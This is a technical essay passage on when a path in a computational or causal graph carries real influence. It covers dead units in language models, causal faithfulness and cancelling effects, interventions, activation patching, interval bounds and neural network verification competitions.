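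Absorption can also make a derivative misleading. A classifier's training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, with a logit of 40 for the correct one and 0 for the other. In double precision, the probability of the correct answer rounds to exactly 1 and the loss to 0. Raising the wrong answer's logit from 0 to 1 leaves the loss at 0. But the software calculates the derivative for that logit from a separate formula, which gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, even though the logit has no influence on the computed loss in this range. *Grokking or Glitching?* points out that the computed derivative for the correct logit is exactly zero, although mathematically the two derivatives should sum to zero. It traces instability in low-precision training to this imbalance.

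### Silent units in trained models

Several groups have counted units that stay silent in trained language models. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta, on more than 20 million tokens of prose, code, mathematics and other text. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared ReLU models with smooth ones. Because the smooth functions GELU and SiLU may never output exactly zero, they counted a smooth unit as dead if its output always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. Cetin and colleagues counted silent units in a model they had trained with a penalty on activity, which reduced the average number of active units per layer from 911 to 29. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, looked for units with both a weak training signal and weak activity compared with the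 rest of their layer.

| Model | Activation | Silent units | Criterion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | ReLU | over 70% in some layers | zero on 20 million tokens | Voita and colleagues |
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23% of the first layer | zero on all test texts | Singh and Sajjad |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.5% of the first layer | within 0.1 of zero | Singh and Sajjad |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% of the first layer | within 0.1 of zero | Singh and Sajjad |
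| 1.5B model with penalty | gated ReLU | over 30% | zero for 1 million tokens | Cetin and colleagues |
| Rnj-1 | gated GELU | 1.1% | weak signal and activity | Dewulf and colleagues |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because only the ReLU rows count exact zeros. A GELU unit that stays within 0.1 of zero still passes on small changes. The silent units are mostly in early layers, and the second half of OPT has none. Chance at the start of training cannot explain these numbers in layers thousands of units wide, because the sign argument gives a negligible probability at that width. Dewulf and colleagues blame Muon, a training algorithm that can keep giving some units very small updates.

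A count of this kind shows only that a unit was never active on the data tested. Voita and colleagues note that their silent units may be impossible to activate, or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. OPT-66B, one of the models they studied, has 5,351 units that detect between one and five particular tokens, usually variants of one word. Such a unit would look dead on a test set without that word. Some other units are active only at the first few positions of a text.

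A larger sample reduces the chance of mistaking a rarely active unit for a dead one, but does not eliminate it. If a unit is active on one token in 100 million, and we treat the tokens as independent, a sample of 20 million has an 82% chance of missing it. Testing several kinds of text helps detect units that specialise in one kind. In Rnj-1, 99.8% of the units that Dewulf and colleagues classed as dead on web text were also dead on code, mathematics and a second set of web text. This makes specialisation an unlikely explanation for their inactivity, but does not rule out that a rare input could activate them.

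A unit that outputs zero on every tested input may still be active on others, so the test proves only that the unit has no effect on the tested inputs. *A Piecewise-Linear Activation Function for Implicit Neural Representations* studies networks that store an image by learning to output the colour at each position. In its ReLU networks, about 42% of the units were zero at every training point. Deleting them leaves the output at those points exactly unchanged, but a deleted unit might have been active between them. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) calls such units "dead on X_S", where X_S is the sample tested. It warns that a high share of them may only mean that the sample is unrepresentative.

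A proof for a continuous domain has to cover inputs that nobody has tested. Deciding whether a ReLU unit is inactive throughout such a domain is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Some units are still easy to check. The signs of two numbers are enough for unit d, and bounds on the pre-activation can prove that others are inactive.

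## Faithfulness in causal inference

A path in a graph doesn't guarantee influence, which is also a problem for researchers who infer causes from data. Unlike a programmer, who has the graph and wants to know which inputs matter, an epidemiologist has records of what varied together and wants to find the graph. Most methods for finding it assume faithfulness, meaning that every causal path produces a statistical dependence in the data. This assumption fails when effects cancel, and statisticians and philosophers have argued for decades about how often that happens. Causal faithfulness is unrelated to the faithfulness of an explanation, which is whether the explanation matches what a model computes.

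### Separation and independence

In a causal graph, the nodes are random variables, and an edge u → v means that u is a direct cause of v. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of each other. If we count the noise terms as inputs, the causal graph is a computational graph with random inputs.

The rule for reading independences off such a graph is d-separation. A trail is a chain of edges followed in either direction, and a node on it is a collider if the edges on both sides point into it. Given a set S of known variables, Geiger, Verma and Pearl call a trail active in *d-Separation* if every collider on it is in S or has a descendant in S, and every other node on it is outside S. Two variables are d-separated given S if no trail between them is active.

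In the running example, b = 3·x1 + x4 is a collider between x1 and x4. If they are independent, we learn nothing about x4 from x1. But if we also know that b is 10, x4 must be 10 − 3·x1. Learning the value of a collider therefore opens a trail through it, while learning the value of any other node on the trail closes the trail.

The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) lists two assumptions that connect the graph to the data. Under the causal Markov condition, variables that are d-separated given S are independent given S. Under faithfulness, variables that are independent given S are d-separated given S.

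For an input and an output, with S empty, d-separation reduces to reachability. An input has no incoming edges, so every trail from it starts forwards. If the trail ever turned backwards, the node at the turn would be a collider, and with S empty this would close the trail. An active trail from an input is therefore a path. The two assumptions then line up with the two directions of the path test:

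| | Computational graph | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| From the graph to the behaviour | no path, so no influence (always valid) | d-separated, so independent (Markov condition) |
| Converse | path, so influence (invalid) | not d-separated, so dependent (faithfulness) |

Like the no-path guarantee, the Markov condition can fail when the graph leaves something out. For example, if a room's temperature sets both x3 and x4, a graph without the temperature wrongly implies that x3 and y are independent.

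Geiger and colleagues report that d-separation is complete, meaning that if it misses an independence, some distribution that fits the graph lacks that independence. A method that uses only the graph therefore can't find more independences. The copying program established the same limit for reachability. *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek, 1995) proved that a single distribution can lack all these independences at once, much as every reachable input had influence in the program whose nodes add up their arguments.

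### Two causes that leave no trace

Consider three variables with independent normal noise terms N1, N2 and N3, each with mean 0 and variance 1:

```
X1 = N1
X2 = 2·X1 + N2
X3 = 6·X1 − 3·X2 + N3
```

X1 has two paths to X3. The direct edge contributes 6 and the path through X2 contributes 2·(−3) = −6, so the covariance of X1 and X3 is zero. Substituting the formula for X2 gives X3 = −3·N2 + N3, which does not contain X1. X1 and X3 are independent although an edge joins them, so the distribution violates faithfulness.

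The violation can make causal discovery algorithms return the wrong graph. The widely used PC algorithm starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge whenever it finds the pair independent, possibly given other variables. Here it deletes the edge between X1 and X3 but keeps the other two, because those pairs remain dependent. X1 and X3 become dependent given X2, with a correlation of about 0.94, as they would if X2 were a collider. The algorithm therefore returns the graph X1 → X2 ← X3.

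More data would not correct this, because the wrong graph fits perfectly. If X3 is pure noise with variance 10, and X2 = 2·X1 − 0.3·X3 plus noise with variance 0.1, the three variables have the same joint distribution as before. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) cites a proof by Zhang and Spirtes that such a cancellation among three variables is undetectable. However, the two graphs imply different effects of interventions. Raising X2 by 1 lowers X3 by 3 in the true model but has no effect on X3 in the wrong one.

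The standard example from medicine comes from Hesslow (1976). Birth control pills can cause thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can also cause thrombosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pregnancy adds 10 cases per 10,000 women, that the pill adds 4, and that taking it lowers the chance of pregnancy from 50% to 10%. Women who do not take the pill then have 5 cases per 10,000, all from pregnancy. Women who take it also have 5, 1 from pregnancy and 4 from the pill. Pill use and thrombosis are therefore independent, although among women who do not become pregnant, only pill users have any cases.

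The two examples look the same in the data, but X1 has no influence on X3, whatever values the noise terms take, while the pill does influence thrombosis. The pill causes the disease in some women and prevents it in others by preventing pregnancy, and these effects average to zero, as in Hernán and Robins's heart transplant example.

### Dependence, influence and paths

Faithfulness is about independence in a distribution, while influence is about what changes when someone sets an input. The two are easiest to compare when an experimenter randomises every input independently. Suppose x1 does not influence y. Then y is a function of the other inputs alone, and since these are independent of x1, so is y. Any dependence between x1 and y therefore shows that x1 influences y, and by the no-path guarantee, influence requires a path:

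dependence → influence → path

An input can have a path to the output without influencing it, as x1 does in the running example. An input can also influence the output even though the two are statistically independent. Suppose instead that y = x1 XOR x2, which is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1, and that x2 is a fair coin flip independent of x1. If x1 is 0, y equals x2, and if x1 is 1, y is the opposite of x2. Either way, y is 1 half the time, so y is independent of x1. Yet changing x1 while holding x2 fixed always changes y.

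This independence requires a fair coin. If x2 is 1 with probability 0.6, then y is 1 with probability 0.6 when x1 is 0 and 0.4 when x1 is 1, so y and x1 are dependent. The influence of x1 on y is the same with either coin.

Marx and colleagues study a noisy version, in which a third, biased coin sometimes flips the result. The three main variables are pairwise independent, so an algorithm that checks only pairs removes all the edges. Testing all three variables together detects the dependence. But the relation is symmetric, since x1 is also y XOR x2 up to noise, so it is impossible to tell which of the three is the effect without data on other variables.

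Encryption works the same way, which makes it hard to follow information through a network by observation alone. Suppose one node sends a random bit r along one edge and m XOR r along another. Each value on its own is independent of the message m, but the next node can combine them to recover m. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) wanted a measure that neuroscientists could use with recordings alone, without interventions. They required that information about a message never vanish from the system and then reappear. The simple measures they tried did not meet this requirement, so they settled on one that is computed from the value on an edge together with values on other edges.

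A path without influence always violates faithfulness when the inputs are independent and random, because the input and output are independent without being d-separated. But many violations are of other kinds. XOR is one, and another arises from conditioning on a common effect:

```
X1 = N1
X2 = X1 + N2
X3 = X1 + X2 + N3
```

Every path here carries influence, yet X1 and X2 are independent given X3. Conditioning on X3 introduces a negative association between X1 and X2, in which a high X1 makes a lower X2 more likely. This exactly offsets the positive effect of X1 on X2. Such a violation of faithfulness matters when reconstructing the graph but doesn't affect whether a path carries influence.

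Yang, Kiyavash and colleagues (2022) give the version of faithfulness closest to "a path implies influence" in *Causal Discovery in Linear Latent Variable Models Subject to Measurement Error*. The first half of their assumption is that no variable has a total effect of zero on any of its descendants. In a linear network, the total effect is the sum of the path products, so this condition rules out exactly the cases where that sum is zero.

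### Edges that can go and edges that cannot

Some violations of faithfulness come from edges that have no effect. If v = 0·u plus noise, a graph without the edge from u to v would fit the distribution just as well. Causal minimality excludes such edges by requiring that removing any edge from the true graph would break the Markov condition. Marx and colleagues call this SGS-minimality, after Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines.

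The cancelling model satisfies minimality because removing any of its three edges implies a false independence, even though the effects along the two paths from X1 to X3 cancel. For example, if we remove the edge from X1 to X3, the remaining chain X1 → X2 → X3 implies that X1 and X3 are independent given X2, but their correlation given X2 is 0.94.

The same distinction separates x1 from x2 in the running program. Since d is zero for every value that c takes, we can delete the edge c → d and replace d with the constant 0. No path then leads from x2 to y, so the reachability test gives the right answer. We can't delete any edge on the paths from x1, because y needs both a and b. Deleting edges one at a time can therefore show that an input has no influence when its path contains a step with constant output, but not when its effects along different paths cancel.

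An edge can also be necessary when no effects cancel. In Galles and Pearl's example, x influences w and w influences v, but x does not influence v. Neither edge on the path from x to v can be removed.

Rules stronger than minimality still do not recover the correct graph for the cancelling model. Frugality, which Forster and colleagues proposed in 2017, selects the graphs with the fewest edges among those that satisfy the Markov condition. For the cancelling model, it selects X1 → X2 ← X3, which has two edges, while the correct graph has three. Frugality does better with XOR. It keeps two edges because no graph with fewer fits the data, but it does not identify which variable is the effect.

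### Deterministic nodes

Every computed node in a neural network is a deterministic function of its arguments. The Markov condition still holds, so d-separation never gives a false independence. But it misses many true independences, because knowing the values of some nodes can determine the values of others.

Suppose the inputs of the running example are independent and random, and x1 and x4 are known. Once x1 is known, the outputs y and z share only b, which x1 and x4 determine, so y and z are independent. But the trail y ← b → z is still active, because b itself is not among the known variables. Geiger and colleagues treat deterministic variables in a separate paper. The remedy is to count a node as known whenever all its arguments are known, which closes the trail at b.

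The extended rule still misses cases where a function's argument can be recovered from its result. Since a = 2·x1, the value of a determines x1. Given a, x1 is therefore constant and independent of b, so the PC algorithm would delete the edge x1 → b, although b changes by 3 per unit of x1. This error cannot be predicted from the graph, because the graph does not show that the function computing a is reversible.

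Running a standard causal discovery algorithm on recorded activations can therefore remove working connections. This happens because the algorithm conditions on computed nodes, so the problem does not affect a comparison of randomised inputs with an output when the conditioning set S is empty.

### The argument that violations have measure zero

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. In a linear model with weights a₁₂, a₁₃ and a₂₃ on its three edges, and noise of variance 1, the covariance of X1 and X3 is

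a₁₃ + a₁₂·a₂₃

For any values of a₁₂ and a₂₃, only one value of a₁₃ makes this zero. The cancelling models therefore form a curved surface in the three-dimensional space of weights. A surface has no volume, so if we draw the weights at random from a smooth distribution, the probability of landing on it is zero.

Meek's general argument covers normal and discrete variables. An independence that the graph does not imply holds only where some polynomial in the parameters equals zero. Because that polynomial is not zero everywhere, its zeros have measure zero, meaning no volume. A graph has finitely many possible independences, so all the violations together also have measure zero. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) drops the restriction to particular families of distributions and uses closeness instead of volume. It proves that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones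 arbitrarily near it, and that all distributions close enough to a faithful one are also faithful.

A similar argument works for some neural networks. Take an input that reaches an output, and two settings s and s′ that differ only in that input. Let θ stand for all the weights and constants, and define

g(θ) = f(s; θ) − f(s′; θ)

Suppose the activation functions are analytic, which means that a power series describes them near every point. Tanh, the sigmoid, GELU and SiLU are all analytic. Then g is analytic in θ, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. It is not zero everywhere, because the weights of the copying program make the output differ between s and s′. For tanh, which always increases, these weights are enough. GELU decreases slightly before it increases, so we also choose the constants to keep its inputs in the range where it increases. The input therefore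 influences the output for almost every choice of weights.

This proof has several gaps:

- ReLU is not analytic, and the settings with dead units fill a region of positive volume, as Grigsby and colleagues proved.
- Tied weights may leave no freedom to break a cancellation. With separate weights, tanh(w·x) − tanh(w′·x) is zero for all x only if w = w′. If the design makes the two units share one weight, it is always zero.
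- With built-in cancellation, as for the key bias in softmax, g is zero for all weights, so there is no copying program to start from.
- Weights stored with few digits do not vary smoothly. If a₁₂, a₁₃ and a₂₃ can each be only +1 or −1 with equal probability, a₁₃ + a₁₂·a₂₃ is zero half the time.

Even where the proof holds, it guarantees only that the influence is not exactly zero. The influence may still be far too small to measure, which is also the main weakness of the argument for faithfulness in causal inference.

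### Near-violations

A statistician can only estimate a correlation from a limited sample. With n samples the error is typically around 1/√n, so 10,000 samples cannot reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero. Meek already suspected that near-violations of faithfulness were the real problem for learning from data.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common near-violations of faithfulness are. They used a stricter condition, λ-strong faithfulness. It requires every correlation, including those conditional on any set of other variables, to be larger than λ in absolute value unless the graph forces it to be zero. Violations of this condition fill a slab around each surface of exact violations, so they have nonzero volume.

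They generated random linear models with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For sparse graphs of 10 variables with an average of two neighbours each, nearly 100% of the models violated the condition at λ = 0.1, about 90% at λ = 0.01 and about 70% at λ = 0.001. The share rose with more variables or more edges.

They also proved lower bounds for graphs of particular shapes. For a tree with p variables, at least 1 − (1 − λ)ᵖ⁻¹ of the models violate the condition, because each of the p − 1 weights is smaller than λ with probability λ. Other shapes have larger exponents. For 10 variables, the bounds come to:

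| Shape of the graph | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Ring (when we ignore the arrows) | 99% | 37% | 4% |
| Eight two-step paths from one variable to another | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 64% |

Weak edges, which would matter little if missed, explain only part of the problem. Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations with every weight at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This helped a great deal for trees, where small correlations come only from multiplying small weights. It helped less for rings and hardly at all for graphs with many parallel paths, where large effects can still cancel.

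These percentages overstate the risk for a single pair of variables. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible sets of other variables to condition on, which makes 11,520 correlations. A model counts as a violation if any one of them is too close to zero when the graph doesn't require it to be zero. For one pair with two paths, the total effect a₁₃ + a₁₂·a₂₃ lies within 0.1 of zero in about 10% of random models. Near-cancellation of a given input's effect is therefore uncommon but not very rare, at least when the weights are random.

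A near-violation of faithfulness in one part of a graph can ruin a conclusion about a strong effect elsewhere. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, considers the effect of X on Y when a third variable Z may be either a common cause of both or a step between them. A fourth variable, W, affects X. If the edge from W to X is weak, the two graphs are very hard to tell apart from the data, although they imply quite different effects. An interval that is valid for both graphs has to span that difference, however large the sample. An analyst who knew the graph could get an interval a tenth as long by collecting a hundred times as much data. If the weak edge is instead between X and Z, the two graphs imply nearly the same effect, so confusing them causes little error.

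Software tests now also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) tests causal discovery algorithms for time series by moving the weights in steps towards full cancellation. A separate test shrinks all effects towards zero.

### Systems selected to cancel

Random weights may be the wrong model for systems shaped for a purpose. In a house with a thermostat, cold weather lowers the indoor temperature directly, but it also makes the heating run, which raises the temperature. If the heating adds 20 degrees minus the outside temperature, the house is always at 20 degrees, so the indoor temperature is independent of the weather. This is not a coincidence, because the thermostat is designed to make the two causal paths cancel.

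Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, argues that evolved systems are highly likely to violate faithfulness because organisms have mechanisms that hold many quantities at equilibrium. The philosopher Weinberger describes a similar reply by Cartwright and Hoover to the argument from improbability. They say we should expect two paths to cancel if a policymaker is trying to make them cancel. In genetics, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, give the example of a gene A that affects gene C both directly and through gene B. B compensates for changes in A, so C stays stable even if something suppresses A.

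These examples undermine the assumption of random weights more than the theorem. Selection can concentrate the weights near values that cancel exactly, but the probability of exact cancellation is still zero as long as the weights' distribution is smooth. Andersen accepts that such systems may not cancel exactly and replies that near-cancellation causes the same problems for inference. That is right for someone who has only data. But exact and near cancellation still differ on the question of influence, because a thermostat that is slightly off lets the weather have a small effect on the indoor temperature.

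Training can select for cancellation in the same way if it penalises dependence on an input. Suppose a developer penalises a classifier whenever two images that differ only in colour get different outputs. Colour affects the output along two paths, whose effects start at p = 6 and q = −4, and the penalty is (p + q)²/2. Each step of gradient descent lowers p and q by the same amount, in proportion to p + q. With a step size of 0.05, p + q shrinks by 10% per step. After 100 steps it is about 0.00005, while p is close to 5 and q close to −5. Both paths remain strong because the gradient depends only on p + q and vanishes as that sum approaches zero.

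Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, would then shrink both paths, since neither serves a purpose. It cannot shrink them away if the network needs them for something else. In the running example, z needs x1 from b, and y needs x4 from b. The program therefore has to subtract x1 through a to keep it out of y. So we should expect cancellation mainly where outputs with different requirements share a node.

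The evidence from language models matches this only loosely. The opposing layers that Patrawala and colleagues report and the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues report cancel only partially, and nobody trained those models to ignore an input. The calculation above also predicts a small, nonzero remainder. Training for invariance may therefore leave an influence that is too small for a test with limited precision to detect.

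### Assuming less and intervening more

The PC algorithm fails on the cancelling model because it uses only observational data. Mazaheri and colleagues replace faithfulness with a weaker assumption about interventions, which they call intervention-immediacy faithfulness. They call B a most immediate child of A if the edge A → B is the only path from A to B. They assume that an intervention on A changes the distribution of each of its most immediate children. This must also hold after the experimenter fixes other variables, which may cut the other paths from A to a child and leave only the edge. If several paths remain, the assumption allows their effects to cancel.

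Every variable with children has at least one most immediate child. The child that comes first in topological order is one, because a second path from the variable to it would have to pass through an earlier child, and there is none.

For the cancelling model, the procedure works as follows:

1. The experimenter sets X1 to a new value. X2 changes but X3 does not.
2. The experimenter sets X2 to a new value. X3 changes, so X1 must have a path to X3 through X2.
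3. To find out whether X1 also has a direct edge to X3, the experimenter fixes X2 and then changes X1. X3 changes by 6 per unit, so the edge exists.

If the direct edge X1 → X3 were missing, X3 would not have changed in the last step. Intervening on one variable at a time could not have shown whether this edge exists, because the results can be consistent with the chain X1 → X2 → X3 both with and without it.

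In general, the method first changes each variable alone to find which others are downstream of it. It then tests each possible edge by fixing enough other variables to block all other paths. If the experimenter can fix any number of variables at once, this recovers the whole graph, and the number of interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. If the limit is k variables, the method still recovers the graph as long as, for every pair of variables with no edge between them, k is larger than the number of variables needed to block all paths between the two. In the graph with eight parallel two-step paths, testing for a direct edge from the first variable to the last requires fixing the eight middle variables while changing the first, so k must be at least 9. With a lower limit, the experimenter could not exclude that edge.

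The weaker assumption is also harder to violate by accident. In linear models with noise of variance 1, a strong version of it requires every weight to have an absolute value of at least λ. A graph of 10 variables with two neighbours each has 10 edges. If the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, about 65% of models violate the condition at λ = 0.1, 10% at λ = 0.01 and 1% at λ = 0.001. The figures for ordinary faithfulness were nearly 100%, 90% and 70%, although λ there sets a minimum for correlations instead of weights.

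Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on 30 random graphs with 10 variables and 25 edges. They counted the corrections (edges added, deleted or reversed) needed to turn each result into the true graph. With no limit on k and interventions ten times as large as the typical noise, the average was about 4. On models with cancelling paths, two methods that rely on independence tests needed about 15 to 19 corrections, while the new method recovered most of the structure. With interventions only as large as the noise, it had no clear advantage. The method requires that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones, and that the experimenter can set variables directly, which is realistic for genes but often not for people or climates.

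The assumption does not cover every failure of faithfulness. If y = x1 XOR x2 and x2 is a fair coin flip, then y is a most immediate child of x1, but setting x1 does not change the distribution of y. The effect appears only when the experimenter also fixes x2.

The procedure recovers the graph, but even a fully recovered graph can contain a path from an input to an output that the input does not influence. In the running example, setting c to −5 makes d equal to 4 and raises y by 20. The experimenter would correctly conclude that the edges c → d and d → y exist. But no value of x2 makes c negative, so x2 does not influence y.

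## Establishing whether an existing path carries influence

Reachability can only show that an input has no influence on an output or that it might have some. For y in the running example, it shows possible influence from x1, x2 and x4, although only x4 has any. To tell these inputs apart, we have to use the node functions, either by running the program or by reasoning about its formulas. Test runs can prove influence but can rarely rule it out. To rule it out, we can use bounds on the program's values, although these cannot prove influence.

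| Method | What it proves if it finds influence | What it proves if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the input and comparing outputs | influence | nothing about untested pairs |
| Derivative at a point | influence, if the domain contains an interval around the point | nothing beyond that point |
| Changing the input with some intermediate values fixed | a path that avoids the fixed values passes on a change | nothing about the input's total influence |
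| Bounds on the difference between two outputs | nothing, because the bounds may be too loose | no influence on the domain |
| Exact search with two copies of the program | influence, with a pair of inputs to check | no influence on the domain |
| Unused-input analysis | nothing | no influence, if the program always finishes |
| Random test of a polynomial | influence | no influence, with a small known probability of error |

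### Test runs and derivatives

If x1 is 0, changing x4 from 0 to 1 changes y from 0 to −2. This one pair of inputs proves that x4 influences y on every domain that contains both. On an infinite domain, finding equal outputs for a finite number of pairs cannot prove that an input has no influence, because infinitely many pairs remain untested.

If the domain is finite, we can in principle test every possible input. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so 50,257 runs are enough to determine whether the token at one position of a given text influences the model's next prediction. But the result holds only for that text, and there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens.

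If 1,000 random pairs all give equal outputs, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all pairs give different outputs, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This claim is true of the routine that recognises a single 12-digit code, where only about two pairs in 10¹² give different outputs, but the code still influences the output. Asiaee calculates confidence intervals of this kind for experiments on the internals of neural networks. An interval for a fixed number of tests is not valid if the experimenter keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, so Asiaee also gives wider intervals that allow for this.

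Derivatives are a quick first test, because one backward pass through a program gives the derivative of an output with respect to every input. A non-zero derivative proves influence, but a zero derivative does not rule it out. For example, ReLU(x − 5) has a zero derivative at x = 0, yet its output changes with x when x is above 5. Hill and Dalle's local patterns have the same limitation.

Comparing outputs can also be a more sensitive test than checking the derivative. If we draw x uniformly at random between −10 and 10, the derivative of ReLU(x − 5) is non-zero with probability 25%. Two independent random values of x give different outputs with probability 44%, because only one of them needs to be above 5.

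### Holding intermediate values fixed

If paths may be cancelling, holding some intermediate values fixed can expose them, as fixing b did for the path from x1 through a. But this measures something different from the input's total influence, which is zero for x1. The program must also be able to produce the fixed values, and it could not produce −5 for c.

Activation patching avoids impossible values by copying them from another run. The experimenter runs the model on a "clean" prompt and a "corrupted" one, then repeats the corrupted run with some components set to their clean values. Asiaee gives a common score for the result:

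recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 1 as 1.

This score can hide an effect. Suppose x1 and x4 are both 1 in the clean run, where y is −2, and both 0 in the corrupted run, where y is 0. Copying a = 2 into the corrupted run changes y to 6, a raw score of −3, which counts as 0. Copying b = 4 changes y to −8, a raw score of 4, which counts as 1. Someone reading only these scores would conclude that a has no effect and b accounts for the whole change, although y depends on both. A counterweight would get a score of 0 for the same reason. If the two runs differ only in x1, the clean and corrupted outputs are equal, so the score's denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

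### Bounds

Interval arithmetic replaces each value in a program with a range that is certain to contain it. In the running example, it shows that −c − 1 is at most −1, so d is dead and x2 has no influence on y. The proof covers every real x2 and needs no test runs.

The same method fails on x1. Let x1 range from 0 to 1 and set x4 to 0. Then 3a lies between 0 and 6, and −2b lies between −6 and 0, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between −6 and 6, although the true sum is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats a and b as independent even though both come from the same x1, so it allows for a large a together with a small b. Splitting the range of x1 into 1,000 equal parts narrows the result to between −0.006 and 0.006 in each part, but no number of parts makes it exactly zero.

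Multiplying out the linear terms does succeed:

3·(2·x1) − 2·(3·x1 + x4) = −2·x4

Mastroeni and Zanardini (2008), in *Data Dependencies and Program Slicing*, give the example z + y − y. A graph built from the variables in each formula has an edge from y because the expression contains y, but the value depends only on z. They want to build dependency graphs using only the variables that affect each value, which would leave fewer edges to follow.

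Many tools for neural networks combine ranges with linear expressions. They keep each value as a linear expression in the inputs for as long as possible, and add an error term at each ReLU that may be active or inactive. If the result is too loose, they use branch and bound, which splits the problem into one case where a ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x, one split at x = 0 is enough, because the expression is linear on each side and simplifies to zero.

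In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly calculate bounds on the differences between two runs of a network. They try to prove that the outputs differ by at most δ whenever each input differs by at most ε. Proving that an input has no influence is the special case where δ is zero and only that input may differ, by any amount. If a ReLU's pre-activation is negative in both runs, the ReLU outputs zero in both, however much the pre-activations differ. This gives another way to show that x2 has no influence.

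For other ReLUs, the output difference lies between zero and the pre-activation difference. The method that Fukuda and colleagues improve on encloses these possibilities between two straight lines. If the pre-activations may differ by up to 1 in either direction, the lines allow the outputs to differ by 0.5 even when the pre-activations are equal. Fukuda and colleagues remove this error by treating positive and negative differences as separate cases. Of 817 problems, their method solved more than splitting on individual neurons did. It can still raise false alarms, so they check each suspected violation by running the network on the two inputs.

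### Searching with two copies

An exact method has to find a differing pair or prove that there is none. We can write the definition of influence as a set of constraints and give it to a solver:

- The first copy of the network computes f(s) and the second computes f(s′).
- The settings s and s′ agree on every input except i.
- The outputs f(s) and f(s′) differ.

If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, they give a pair (s, s′) that proves influence. If it proves that no such values exist, input i does not influence the output anywhere in the domain. For a numerical output, we can instead maximise f(s) − f(s′). The maximum is never negative, because s and s′ may be equal, and it is zero exactly when there is no influence.

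The linear steps of a ReLU network are already linear constraints. Each ReLU needs an extra variable t, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. If h = ReLU(v) and v lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ U·t, h ≤ v − L·(1 − t)

The constraints for each ReLU force its output h to equal its input v when the binary variable t is 1, and to be 0 when t is 0. Once every t has a value, only linear constraints remain, and a computer can solve those quickly. But two copies of a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2²ⁿ combinations of t values. Solvers reduce this number by using bounds to identify units that are always active or always inactive, since those units need no t.

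Suppose each input of the running example lies between −10 and 10. The bounds show that d is 0 in both copies. The linear constraints then give a maximum of 0 if only x1 or only x2 differs. If only x4 differs, the maximum is 40, at x4 = −10 in the first copy and 10 in the second.

An exact search also shows that the earlier units p and q are never active together, because the solver finds that the constraints for this combination contradict each other. Separate ranges for the two units do not rule the combination out.

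This method can be used to check fairness. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes individual fairness as the requirement that sensitive features such as gender or race not influence a network's predictions, either for one sample or across a whole domain. A proof for one applicant does not cover other applicants. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) writes the whole-domain version as a formula with two copies of a network. The formula is satisfied when the copies' inputs have different sensitive features, the same other categorical features, and other numerical features within ε of each other, and the two predicted classes differ. If no values satisfy the formula, the network is fair in this sense.

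The formula also requires the network's confidence in its first prediction to exceed a threshold, so a proof does not cover less confident predictions. It compares only the predicted classes, so a network would still count as fair if gender changed an applicant's score but never the decision.

### How large a network solvers can handle

We need two copies only if the other inputs may vary. If they are fixed, the original output is a known number, and one copy is enough to check whether any value of input i changes it. Most tasks in the annual competition for neural network verifiers are of this simpler kind. An example is checking whether small changes to the pixels of a given image can change the predicted class.

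*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes how the competing tools work. NNV first tries sample inputs to find a counterexample, then calculates loose bounds, then tighter ones, and uses an exact calculation last. PyRAT always reaches an answer on ReLU networks if it has enough time.

Time is what usually runs out. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN:

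| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

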